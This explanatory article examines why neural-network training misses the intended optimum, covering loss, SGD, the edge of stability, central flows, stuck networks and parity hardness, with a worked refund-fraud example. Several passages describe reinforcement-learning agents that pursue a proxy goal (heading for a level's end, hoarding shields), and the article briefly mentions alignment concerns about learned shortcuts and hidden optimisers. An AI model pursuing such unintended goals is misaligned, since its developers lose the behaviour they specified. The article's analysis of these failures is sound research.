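# Why Deep Learning Training Falls Short of the Intended Optimum

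## What training is asked to do, and what counts as a failure of learning

Deep learning is a way of producing software without writing out its rules. A developer picks a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They then gather examples of the desired behaviour and run an algorithm that changes the parameters until the network's outputs on those examples score well. Nearly all current AI systems, including chatbots, are built with some version of this process.

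Developers specify the behaviour they want only indirectly, through examples and a scoring rule. Much of the writing on how AI systems go wrong concerns bad examples, bad scoring rules, or a world that changes after training. But training can also miss when the examples and the scoring rule are both right. In that case the wanted behaviour has the best score, but training ends at a different behaviour that scores nearly as well.

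### Parameters, loss and updates

These networks are large. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the company DeepSeek, reports 552 billion parameters in the model's main network and 45 trillion tokens of training data. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image. The mechanics are easier to follow in a tiny example.

Suppose a shop wants a model to decide on small refunds. The rule is to approve every request unless staff have flagged the account for suspected fraud, and 1 request in 100 comes from a flagged account. Each training example pairs a past request, which shows whether the account is flagged, with the correct decision. For each request, the model outputs a probability of "approve".

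The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. For a decision like this one, developers usually define it as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, measured in nats. The loss is 0.01 nats if that probability was 0.99, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The training distribution is the distribution from which the examples come, in this case the stream of refund requests with its 1 per cent of flags. The population loss is the average loss over that whole distribution. Developers can't compute it exactly because they have only a sample, so they train the model to reduce the average loss over the sample.

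The data and loss together set requirements for the model's behaviour, such as approving ordinary accounts and refusing flagged ones. These requirements form the constraint set. The intended optimum is the solution that meets all of them and that the developer meant to specify.

To get there, developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a relative of it. The algorithm draws a random handful of examples, the minibatch, and computes the gradient g, a list that holds, for each parameter, the rate at which the minibatch's loss rises as that parameter increases. Then it moves every parameter a little the other way:

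θ ← θ − η·g

Here θ stands for all the parameters and η is the learning rate, which scales each update. The algorithm repeats the update with a new minibatch each time until the run ends.

The smallest model that could learn the refund rule has two parameters, a and b. It computes a score s, equal to a for an ordinary account and a + b for a flagged one, and turns the score into an approval probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If both parameters start at 0, every request gets probability 0.5. For a minibatch of 100 requests with one flagged, the gradient is then −0.49 for a and 0.005 for b. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update moves a to 0.049 and b to −0.0005. Both changes go in the right direction, towards more approvals in general and fewer for flagged accounts, but the change in a is 98 times larger. About 37 per cent of minibatches of this size will contain no flagged requests, and those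 leave b unchanged. This model reaches the intended rule if training runs long enough, because its loss has no points short of the optimum where training can get stuck, but large networks have no such guarantee.

A real run repeats the update many times. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open language models, lists minibatches of 4,194,304 tokens and a total of 5.93 trillion tokens for the main training stage of the 7-billion-parameter model, which works out at about 1.4 million updates. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the learning rate rises to 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps and later falls to 6.0 × 10⁻⁵. Developers of such models mostly prefer optimisers such as AdamW and Muon, which rescale or reshape the gradient before taking the step. The loop is otherwise the same.

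The initial parameters and the order of the data are chosen at random. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so a developer can repeat a run or deliberately vary it. The *Olmo 3* team ran one later stage of the larger model's training twice, with different seeds for the data order, and averaged the two sets of parameters. Even with a fixed seed, two runs may differ. Computers round as they add, so a sum depends slightly on the order of addition, and parallel chips do not add in a fixed order unless they are programmed to. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes routines that the company's engineers wrote to make training repeatable bit for bit.

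### What the flag is worth

How much does the refund model lose by never looking at the flag? It then has to give every request the same approval probability, and the best choice is 0.99, the share of requests that deserve approval. Its loss is

−0.01 ln 0.01 − 0.99 ln 0.99 ≈ 0.056 nats.

The intended rule has a loss of 0, although a model like the two-parameter one can only approach that, because its probabilities never quite reach 1. Learning the exception therefore lowers the loss by at most 0.056 nats. The untrained model, which assigns probability 0.5 to everything, starts at a loss of 0.693. Learning to approve almost everybody, which doesn't require using the flag, accounts for 92 per cent of the drop from there to 0.

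With rarer flags the reward shrinks quickly:

| Flagged requests | Loss of the best predictor that ignores the flag (nats) | Part of the fall from 0.693 to 0 that needs no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.056 | 91.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0079 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0010 | 99.85% |

In the last row, the data still specify the rule completely, because every flagged request in the training distribution has the correct label, the flag is visible in the input, and only following the rule gives a loss of 0. But a model that hasn't learned what the flag means has a loss of only 0.001 nats.

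A gap of 0.001 is about the size of the differences between language-model training settings that a single run cannot reliably rank. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) compares learning rates for a model of 360 million parameters. The two leading settings ended with average losses of 2.4179 and 2.4185 over three seeds, but their order was reversed in one of the seeds. The comparison is loose, since those figures average over text prediction of every kind, and a gap that is hard to see on a loss curve is not necessarily hard to learn. The flag-blind model has a loss of 9.2 nats on each flagged request, so the push towards the rule is strong when one appears, but only one example in 10,000 is flagged.

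### Learning failure and its neighbours

If training on these data produces a model that approves everybody, that is a learning failure, because the data and the loss specify the intended optimum but training ended elsewhere.

A recent source for the idea that "Perfect specification is not enough" is *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers want. Its thought experiment gives a model a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, and assumes that these single out one coherent way of behaving, so that the aligned behaviour is the unique minimum of the population loss. The paper argues that the text will still leave openings for shortcuts, which are rules simpler than the intended one that give the right answer on most or all training examples. Training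 could settle on one of these shortcuts and perhaps stay there. The mathematical core of the argument concerns Bayesian statistics, where a simpler solution with somewhat higher loss can be more probable than a complex one with lower loss while data are limited. That SGD behaves similarly is a hypothesis with some experimental support. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) has since extended the argument to models that learn from rewards.

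*Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the phrase "learning failure" much more broadly. There, the term covers a model that does well on its training loss and then acts unsafely in another setting. The possible causes it lists include a change in the inputs, a hostile prompt, a misspecified reward signal, a lapse of human oversight and the emergence of a hidden optimiser inside the network. The list is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but the causes need different fixes. For example, better labels don't help a model that failed to learn from correct ones.

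A specification failure occurs when the data or the loss favour behaviour that the developer does not want. In the shop, staff might have waved through flagged accounts that belonged to big spenders and recorded those decisions as correct. A model that copies those decisions has learned what it was trained to learn. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. In actual use there would be no ink, because the model would be run before a doctor had judged the lesion. But since the ink in the data reflected the doctors' judgement, the predictor with the lowest loss had to use it, and a perfect optimiser would have made the problem worse.

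Underspecification is a separate problem, in which several solutions meet the constraint set equally well. Suppose the flagged accounts in the shop's records were exactly those less than a month old. "Refuse flagged accounts" and "refuse new accounts" would then have the same loss, so further optimisation could not pick the right one. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. They tested production-grade models for images, medical scans, language and health records, and found that models with equal scores on ordinary test data could behave differently on specially designed tests, even when their training differed only in the seed.

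Their definition is looser than "equally well", though. It includes every predictor whose loss is similar and close to the best, so the flag-blind model might qualify when 1 request in 10,000 is flagged. A test set of 10,000 requests will contain one flagged case on average and, 37 per cent of the time, none. The strict version separates failures of specification from failures of training more clearly. If enough further test data would eventually show that the intended rule performs better, the specification is adequate and the failure is in training. In practice, a developer who has only the small test set cannot tell which kind of failure has occurred.

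A model can also fail under a changed distribution, doing well on the kind of data it trained on and badly on something new. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a well-known example from a video game. The agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin, but during training, collecting the coin was closely correlated with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to head for the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct, and the error showed only when the coin was no longer at the end of the level.

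The boundary with learning failure is not always sharp. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a grid world where an agent earns a point for each apple, loses one when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. The change of distribution exposed the habit, but Shah and colleagues point out that training did contain the information needed to tell the two goals apart, since the agent ate some apples for reward and never got any reward for a shield. Preferring shields lost the agent very little reward in those short episodes, much as ignoring the flag loses little in the shop.

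A learning failure can have little effect on the loss until the data distribution changes. The flag-blind model from the 1-in-10,000 case approves every request with probability 0.9999 and has a loss of 0.001. If a wave of fraud raises the flagged share to 1 in 10, the same model has a loss of 0.92, which is worse than if it gave approval a probability of 0.5 every time. An observer would probably blame the fraud, although a model that had learned the rule would still have a low loss.

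### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

Learning theory has an older way of sorting errors, which measures their size. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, start from the excess error: the population loss of the model that training returns, minus the lowest population loss that any function could have. They split it into a sum:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

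Approximation error is the gap in population loss between the best possible function and the best one in the chosen family. If the shop's software never passes the flag to the model, and 1 request in 100 comes from a flagged account, the model's loss can't fall below 0.056 nats however long it trains. Estimation error comes from training on a sample instead of the whole distribution. If the sample of past requests happens to contain no flagged accounts, a model can fit it perfectly by approving everybody. Optimisation error is the additional population loss that arises when the algorithm doesn't return the best fit to the sample.

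Learning failure falls under optimisation error because the network can represent the intended rule and the sample contains enough flagged cases to single it out, but training still returns another solution. The category fits imperfectly because Bottou and Bousquet assume for simplicity that the best solution is unique at each stage, which rules out underspecification. For their results on particular algorithms, they also assume a loss with a single minimum, which deep networks do not have.

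They argue that when computing time is the limit, a developer may do better to accept a rough optimum and spend the time on more examples. In their analysis, the number of SGD updates grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the tolerance, or how far from the best fit the developer is willing to stop. Reducing the tolerance from 0.056 to 0.001 would thus take about 56 times as many updates. They conclude that stochastic methods, the worst optimisers in their comparison, give the best results on new data.

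That is good advice for average performance, and large-scale deep learning has broadly followed it. But a tolerance limits only the total shortfall, not which requirements go unmet. If the flag appears in 1 request out of 10,000, a tolerance of 0.002 allows both a model that is very slightly underconfident about everything and one that has never learned what the flag means. Developers of large models rarely set a tolerance anyway. They train on a fixed number of tokens and then stop. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, reports that all but the smallest finished their main training stage with the learning rate still at its peak, after which the developers averaged the last few saved versions.

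## Where training stops: flat loss curves without an optimum

Training curves often flatten long before a run ends. When researchers measured large networks, they found that the parameters kept moving and the gradient stayed well above zero while the loss levelled off, so a flat curve does not show that the parameters have settled at the best setting they can reach.

### Stationary points and the 2/sharpness rule

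Much of optimisation theory concerns how quickly an algorithm approaches a stationary point, a parameter setting where the gradient of the full loss is zero and a full-data update changes nothing. A stationary point need not be a minimum. *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the function f(θ₁, θ₂) = 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂ as a stand-in for a training loss. At (0, 0) both slopes are zero and f is 0, but f is about −1 at (−0.1, 0.1) and reaches its lowest value, −100, at (−π/2, π/2). The origin is a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A local minimum is also stationary, even if the loss is much lower elsewhere.

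The guarantee of reaching a stationary point depends on the learning rate η. If the loss is a parabola with curvature a, each update multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηa. The distance shrinks if η is below 2/a, but above that value every update overshoots and lands further away on the other side. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bowl with curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. With a learning rate of 0.09, the multipliers are −0.8 and 0.91, so both distances shrink. With 0.11, they are −1.2 and 0.89. After 50 updates, the distance in the flat direction has shrunk to 0.3 per cent of its starting value, but the distance in the steep direction has grown about 9,000-fold.

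The direction of greatest curvature therefore sets the limit. This curvature is called the sharpness, and it equals the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the data for every update. If the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout a full-batch run, each update lowers the loss and the gradient shrinks towards zero.

### A steady loss with a large gradient

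Zhang and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice by training ResNet-101, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used a standard schedule of 90 epochs, or passes through the data, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of 10 every 30 epochs. Within each 30-epoch stage the loss settled, but the gradient norm, the length of the full gradient, stayed roughly constant.

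To test whether the learning rate was too high, the researchers repeated the run at constant rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The gradient norm did not approach zero in any of these runs, and the smaller rates produced larger gradients. To test whether 90 epochs were too few, they extended the run at 0.01 to 300 epochs. They saw no clear progress after about epoch 50, and the gradient norm did not come down. They also considered measurement error, because estimating a gradient from a sample of the data inflates its norm. Their estimate fell from 2.68 on a few hundred images to 0.70 on about 164,000, but it had almost stopped falling at that sample size.

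The remaining possible explanation was that ResNet's loss has kinks, because the network's units output zero for every negative input. So the team trained Transformer-XL, a language model that they describe as free of such kinks, on the Wikipedia text of WikiText-103. They saw the same pattern as with ResNet, both at constant learning rates of 0.00005, 0.0001 and 0.00025 and with a schedule that started at 0.00025 and fell along a cosine curve.

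When they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of images, the gradient norm did go to zero. That network could fit its training data almost perfectly, and as the loss on every example goes to zero, so does the gradient. A large language model that reads most of its text only once cannot fit it that well, so the ImageNet result is probably the better guide to its behavior.

The sine function shows how a loss can level off without the parameters settling. At its minimum the curvature is 100 in both directions, so the learning-rate threshold is 2/100 = 0.02. With a learning rate of 0.01, the multiplier is 0, and parameters that start 0.1 away along one axis land within 0.0002 of the minimum after one update. With a rate of 0.04, the multiplier is −3, so a distance of 0.01 grows to 0.03, then 0.09, then 0.27, on alternating sides of the minimum. The growth stops because the slope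 of a sine curve weakens further out, and the parameters end up jumping among a few points. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, they were still jumping after 2,000 updates.

In this case, the loss settles only as an average over time. If the parameters keep visiting the same points in a repeating pattern, the running average of the loss approaches the average over those points. The average gradient norm also settles, but it can't settle at zero, because parameters with a zero gradient would not move. Ordinary training curves show this kind of average, since the software usually reports the mean of minibatch losses computed while the parameters are changing. When Zhang and colleagues instead computed the loss with the parameters held fixed at the end of each epoch, the ImageNet curve was much rougher.

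The paper also proves that the average change in the loss per update must shrink to zero. The changes over n updates add up to the difference between the first loss and the last, because the intermediate values cancel. As long as the loss is bounded, dividing that difference by n gives a number that goes to zero, however the parameters move. Most of the proof is needed to show that the parameters stay bounded, which the paper does for SGD with weight decay (which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero) and a suitable starting point. Random minibatches add a remainder that shrinks like 1/√n.

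The theorem doesn't bound how high the loss can be when it stops changing. It also doesn't prove that the average loss converges, and the paper cites a counterexample from general dynamical systems theory in which such an average drifts forever. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that training has found what the developer specified.

### The edge of stability

Experiments by Cohen and colleagues suggest that gradients are larger at smaller learning rates because training moves the parameters into regions whose sharpness matches the learning rate. This increase in gradient size would be odd if the loss were a fixed bowl. The experiments used full-batch gradient descent, so random minibatches were not involved.

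In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the threshold is 2/0.01 = 200. The sharpness climbed steadily until it reached 200. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, a little wider each time. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling, but around 215 updates later the loss spiked. On a parabola the swings would have kept growing without limit, but in the network they stopped growing, and the loss went on falling over the long run, with many short rises. From then on, the sharpness hovered at or just above the threshold. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

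They then lowered the learning rate partway through a run, from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started to climb and stopped only when training was back at the edge of stability. Something in training keeps pushing towards sharper regions, and the learning rate determines where the push ends. The paper reports the same behaviour for several kinds of image network and for a small language model, but does not explain why the sharpness rises.

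A developer could avoid this with a learning rate small enough to stay below the threshold, but training would take far more updates. Cohen and colleagues calculated how many for VGG, a standard image network. Along the path that gradient descent follows when the steps are extremely small, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To keep training stable throughout, the learning rate would have to be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and training would need at least 16,622 updates. With a rate of 0.16, the same network finished in 329 updates. The condition behind the classical guarantee therefore fails at any learning rate a developer would want to use on such a network.

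The exact threshold holds only for full-batch training. With SGD, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, and nobody can yet compute that value from the settings. Larger learning rates and smaller minibatches still lead to less sharp regions.

### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why the swings don't run away. Write θ̄ for the parameters averaged over the swings, x for the current displacement from θ̄ along the steepest direction, L for the loss and S for the sharpness. Expanding the gradient around θ̄ and averaging over time gives

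average gradient ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + ½ · (average of x²) · ∇S(θ̄)

A term proportional to x averages out because the displacement is positive as often as negative, but the x² term remains because x² is never negative. Since updates move against the gradient, the x² term pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness, and the push is stronger when the swings are wider. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the swings grow until this push brings the sharpness back below 2/η, and then they die away.

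The exact swings are often chaotic, but the long-run path depends only on their average square. Only one value of that average cancels the upward drift in sharpness and holds it at 2/η. Putting that value into the equation gives a smooth path, the central flow. Cohen and colleagues tested several kinds of network and found that this flow predicted the path of the parameters and the smoothed loss. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training, and the predictions get worse at very large learning rates and after large loss spikes.

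The theory also splits the average training loss into two parts. With one swinging direction, these are the loss at θ̄ and the average of x² divided by η. If the learning rate is 0.01 and the typical swing is 0.01, the swings add 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01 nats. That is ten times the extra loss from the refund model ignoring a flag that appears on 1 request in 10,000. The loss along the central flow falls steadily even while the measured loss fluctuates, although the limit on sharpness slows the fall.

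The learning rate η also limits which solutions training can reach, because the central flow never enters a region where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Suppose the only settings that implement the intended rule have a sharpness of 500. A run with a learning rate of 0.01 has a threshold of 200, so it could not settle at any of them, however low their loss. At a learning rate of 0.003, the threshold is 667, which no longer rules them out. Nobody knows how often this matters, because the earlier experiments did not establish whether sharp solutions differ from flatter ones in any important way.

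### What lowering the learning rate recovers

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss often drops quickly when they do. Zhang and colleagues prove that once the average loss has stopped changing at a given learning rate, lowering the rate enough will reduce the expected loss on the next update, unless the parameters have visited only stationary points. Their proof does not cover where the parameters end up after that update. In the ImageNet run with the standard schedule, the gradient stayed large even after the learning rate had dropped.

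*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes picturing the loss landscape of language models as a steep valley with a river running through it. The river is a line along the valley floor on which the gradient points in the flattest direction of the loss. The loss is the height of the river at the nearest point plus the height of the parameters above it on the hillside. A high learning rate moves the parameters downstream quickly, but random variation between minibatches keeps throwing them up the slopes. A low rate keeps them near the river but moves them downstream slowly.

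The river-valley picture explains the odd loss curve of the schedule in the paper's title. After a short warm-up, the learning rate stays constant for most of the run, and the loss looks worse than it does on a cosine schedule. Over roughly the last tenth, the learning rate drops sharply and the loss drops with it, often ending up lower than on the cosine schedule. Under this picture, most of the progress had already happened, but the swings had hidden it. Averaging saved versions of the parameters has a similar effect, which helps explain how the *K2-Horizon* developers could finish with the learning rate still at its peak.

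The valley is a conjecture. Wen and colleagues support it by measuring the loss along straight lines between saved versions of a language model. The loss dips and rises again between two versions from the constant phase, as it would between opposite hillsides, but falls smoothly between two from the decay phase. Other groups have described similar shapes under names such as "ravine" and "ill-conditioned valley", and *Through the River* (2025) uses the valley picture to compare several strategies for long training runs.

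Wen and colleagues suggest that the river corresponds to tokens that the context largely determines, such as facts, and the hillsides to tokens where many continuations are plausible. They reproduced the effect in a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it. The model learned the predictable tokens during the constant phase, and the decay phase mainly improved its probabilities for the uncertain ones. If large models behave the same way, an exact rule such as "refuse flagged accounts" belongs to the river, where progress may be very slow in some stretches. A sharp drop in loss during the decay phase would then be poor evidence that the model had learned the rule.

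### Spikes, rollbacks and running out of compute

Small bounces in the loss are normal at the edge of stability, but large runs sometimes produce much bigger ones. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from developers' technical reports. The loss occasionally surged while Meta trained LLaMA. A run of Google's PaLM diverged and did not recover, so its developers resumed training from earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the training state).

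A rollback discards the updates made since the checkpoint and gives the run another chance to get past the surge. It leaves the parameters no closer to an optimum than they were at the checkpoint. It is unclear whether these surges come from the self-correcting swings described by the central-flow theory, which was built for much quieter conditions.

Some disturbances permanently damage training. In the same paper, the team briefly raised the learning rate while training controllers for a simulated running robot. Training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, collapsed and never recovered, while two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, continued from a similar level of performance.

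Most large language models stop training because the developer has spent the planned amount of computing. The constant-learning-rate phase of Wen and colleagues' schedule could in principle go on indefinitely. They ran it to targets of 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens for models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, and lowered the learning rate at each target to get a usable model. The models could still have learned more after each of these stopping points.

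Stopping early can be the best use of a compute budget, because the compute that further training would use could go toward a larger model. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss is N^(−0.3) + D^(−0.3), where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, both in convenient units, and that training compute is proportional to N × D. A model with N = 1 and D = 1 has an avoidable loss of 2.00. A model a quarter of the size, trained on four times as many tokens, uses the same compute and has an avoidable loss of 1.52 + 0.66 = 2.18. The smaller model is within 0.66 of the loss it would reach with unlimited data, while the larger model is 1.00 away, but the smaller model's loss is still higher. A developer with this compute budget would therefore get a lower loss by training the larger model and stopping while its curve is still falling.

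Developers estimate such curves, called scaling laws, from training runs at several budgets. Like the tolerance in Bottou and Bousquet's analysis, scaling laws concern only the average loss, so if developers use them to choose a budget, training could easily end before the refund model learns a rare flag.

### A network that stops at the wrong answer

In most of these cases, more training or a lower learning rate would reduce the loss further. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) proves that a network can also get permanently stuck at a wrong solution, however many parameters it has.

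The network has one hidden layer. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative (the ReLU function), multiplies the result by an output weight, and adds it to the output. The training set has three points. For example, inputs of −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with targets of 1, 0.1 and 1 satisfy the theorem's conditions. These points form a V, which two units can fit exactly, one for each arm. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the points. All weights start very small. The analysis assumes infinitesimally small steps on the full data, so neither noise nor overshooting can explain why training falls short.

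While the weights are tiny, the network outputs almost zero for every input, and the units turn much faster than they grow. In this example, units with positive output weights can turn towards only one direction, the average of the inputs weighted by their targets. Units that are inactive on all three points never move. The rest line up and then grow together, acting as a single unit that is active on every point. On these data, such a unit can only produce a straight line. It ends up at the best-fitting line, which predicts 0.7 everywhere and has a loss of 0.09, although a loss of 0 is possible.

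The prediction at the middle point is now 0.6 too high, and each outer prediction is 0.3 too low. A unit with a negative output weight could lower the middle prediction. But because of the ReLU's shape, lowering it by a small amount d also lowers the two outer predictions by at least 2d in total. The loss falls by 0.6d at the middle but rises by at least 0.3 × 2d at the outer points, so there is no net improvement. A positive unit that responded to only one outer point would help, but no unit points that way after the early phase. Depending on the starting weights, the network ends at a saddle point or a local minimum. In a simulation with similar data, the network's predictions still lay on the straight line after two million updates.

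Boursier and Flammarion's result is compatible with the theorems by Chizat and Bach and by Wojtowytsch, which guarantee that networks reach the global minimum in the limit of infinitely many units. Those theorems require the units to keep covering every direction, so that some unit can always grow and reduce the loss. To ensure this, they assume either a smooth function in place of the ReLU or infinite data. With ReLU units and three data points, early alignment can destroy the coverage. How small the starting weights must be for this to happen does not depend on the number of units, so the result also holds in the infinite-width limit.

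Other guarantees cover networks that start with large weights. Gradient descent then provably finds a global minimum, but the weights barely change from their random starting values. The network hardly learns any useful features of the data and may do badly on new examples.

The failure on three points also requires every output weight to start at least as large as the unit's input weights. Without that condition, the network reaches the global minimum on these data. Boursier and Flammarion expect similar failures elsewhere. In one of their experiments, a network got stuck with the equivalent of 5 units on data that needed 8, even though its starting weights did not meet the condition. They suggest that starting weights of intermediate size may work best in practice, but that case is harder to analyse than either extreme.

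## Solutions that exist but that gradients cannot find

Boursier and Flammarion's network got stuck because of how its units lined up, and different starting weights would have prevented this. For some targets, though, changing the starting weights or the network hardly helps, because the gradient is almost the same whichever solution is correct.

### The worst case

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which checks whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit every example in a given training set is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves an NP-complete problem, such as the travelling-salesman problem, quickly on every large case. Finding the weights is at least as hard as deciding whether they exist, so unless fast methods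 exist for all NP-complete problems, every training algorithm will be slow or fail on some sets of examples, even for this tiny network.

The proof constructs those examples from a puzzle about dividing a set of items into two groups, so any weights that fit the examples also solve the puzzle. There is no reason to expect ordinary data to have this structure. Blum and Rivest also point out that a different network or input encoding may make a hard training problem easy. In one variant with three-valued inputs, the output unit computes whether exactly one hidden unit is on, and training is again NP-complete. But a single unit that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can fit any examples that this network can fit, and standard methods find its weights quickly. The theorem shows that hard data sets exist, but it doesn't help a developer judge whether a particular data set is hard.

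### Parity

Parity is a more informative example. Suppose the refund form had 30 yes/no boxes, customers ticked each box at random with probability one half, and the shop approved a request whenever the number of ticks in some secret subset of the boxes was even. A form with d boxes has 2^d such subsets, and each gives a different rule.

Any two of these rules agree on exactly half of all forms. If the secret subset is boxes 1 and 2 and the model has guessed boxes 1 and 3, the two rules agree only when boxes 2 and 3 have the same value. A guess that is wrong about one box gives the right answer half the time, the same as a guess that is wrong about every box. The model therefore gets no credit for coming close, much as a reinforcement learner gets no reward for partial progress if only a rare complete success is rewarded.

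Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this does to the gradient. Fix the network's parameters, compute the gradient of the population loss for each possible target, and take the average squared distance of these gradients from their mean. This variance measures how much the gradient depends on which target is true. They proved that

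variance ≤ G²/2^d,

where G² bounds the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters.

The reason is easiest to see for squared error, where the loss gradient is the average of (network output − target) × (gradient of the output). The target affects this average only through its correlation with the gradient of the output, which for any one parameter is a fixed function of the input. The 2^d parities are uncorrelated with one another, so their squared correlations with a fixed function add up to at most the function's mean square. The average squared correlation per parity is therefore at most 1/2^d of that mean square.

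At d = 30, 1/2^d is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since variance is a squared quantity, the gradients for two different targets typically differ by about G/33,000. The random error in a minibatch gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If the gradient on a single example has a length of about G, the minibatch needs roughly a billion examples, as many as there are possible forms, before its error is as small as that difference.

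The bound holds for any differentiable network, including deeper or wider ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, which is enough to represent every parity over d bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of updates fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 training did no better than random guessing in a reasonable time. The difficulty comes from not knowing which bits the parity counts. When the rule always counts every bit, researchers have found networks that learn it.

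Ignoring the rare fraud flag barely raised the loss, but missing the parity raises it substantially. A model that hasn't found the parity can do no better than give every request a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693 nats, while the true rule has a loss of 0. The data also determine the rule completely, so missing it is clearly a failure of learning. Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving such equations, recovers the subset from little more than d examples.

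### Statistical queries

The general theory behind this result is the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In this model, a learning algorithm chooses a function that maps each example to a value between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data distribution, with an error of at most τ, the tolerance. It has no access to individual examples. The error can be adversarial, meaning it can hinder the algorithm as much as the tolerance allows. A gradient is also an average over the data, so gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients fits the model.

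For a random parity, almost any query has nearly the same true answer under nearly every target. An adversary can always return that common answer, so the algorithm learns nothing about which subset of bits defines the parity. The algorithm therefore needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance. Gaussian elimination avoids this limit because it uses exact individual examples, but a few wrong labels are enough to make it fail.

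SGD does not quite fit the model either, because its errors come from random sampling rather than an adversary, and it computes gradients on individual examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) argues that the variance bound does not prove that SGD cannot learn parities, because the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on a list of random inputs. Researchers have since designed a highly artificial network on which SGD in effect carries out Gaussian elimination. There is strong but mostly experimental evidence that parities are hard for standard networks to learn.

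### Sparse parities and hidden progress

Parities become easier to learn if only a few bits matter. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on parities of k bits out of n. With n = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible subsets of 4 bits. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong subsets, so 25 examples will almost always leave only the right one. A method restricted to noisy queries needs on the order of n^k queries, which is 810,000 here.

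Many kinds of network solved the small cases, and the number of updates they needed grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. In the main experiments, which covered n up to 30 and k up to 4, every combination of settings had at least one learning rate at which a fifth or more of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 updates. In most of the training curves, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose sharply.

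Barak and colleagues explain the plateau with a small difference in the gradient. For a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, the full gradient pushes the weight on a relevant bit slightly harder than the weight on an irrelevant one. The gap is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), or about 0.006 for n = 30 and k = 4, and averaging over some 27,000 examples is enough to detect it. Training gradually amplifies the gap, but loss and accuracy stay flat until the relevant weights stand out. During the plateau, the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value grows steadily. If SGD were searching at random, some runs would find the answer early, but they saw none that did in a million runs.

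A developer who stops a run on the plateau gets a model that performs at chance. The favourable scaling also has limits, because the exponent got worse on larger problems.

### Leap complexity

A target that is hard to learn by itself may be easy to learn as part of a larger one. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, a parity is the product of the relevant bits, and any function of the bits is a weighted sum of such products. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) defines the leap of a target by ordering the products in its sum and finding the largest number of new bits that any one product introduces. The leap is the smallest value of this number over all orderings.

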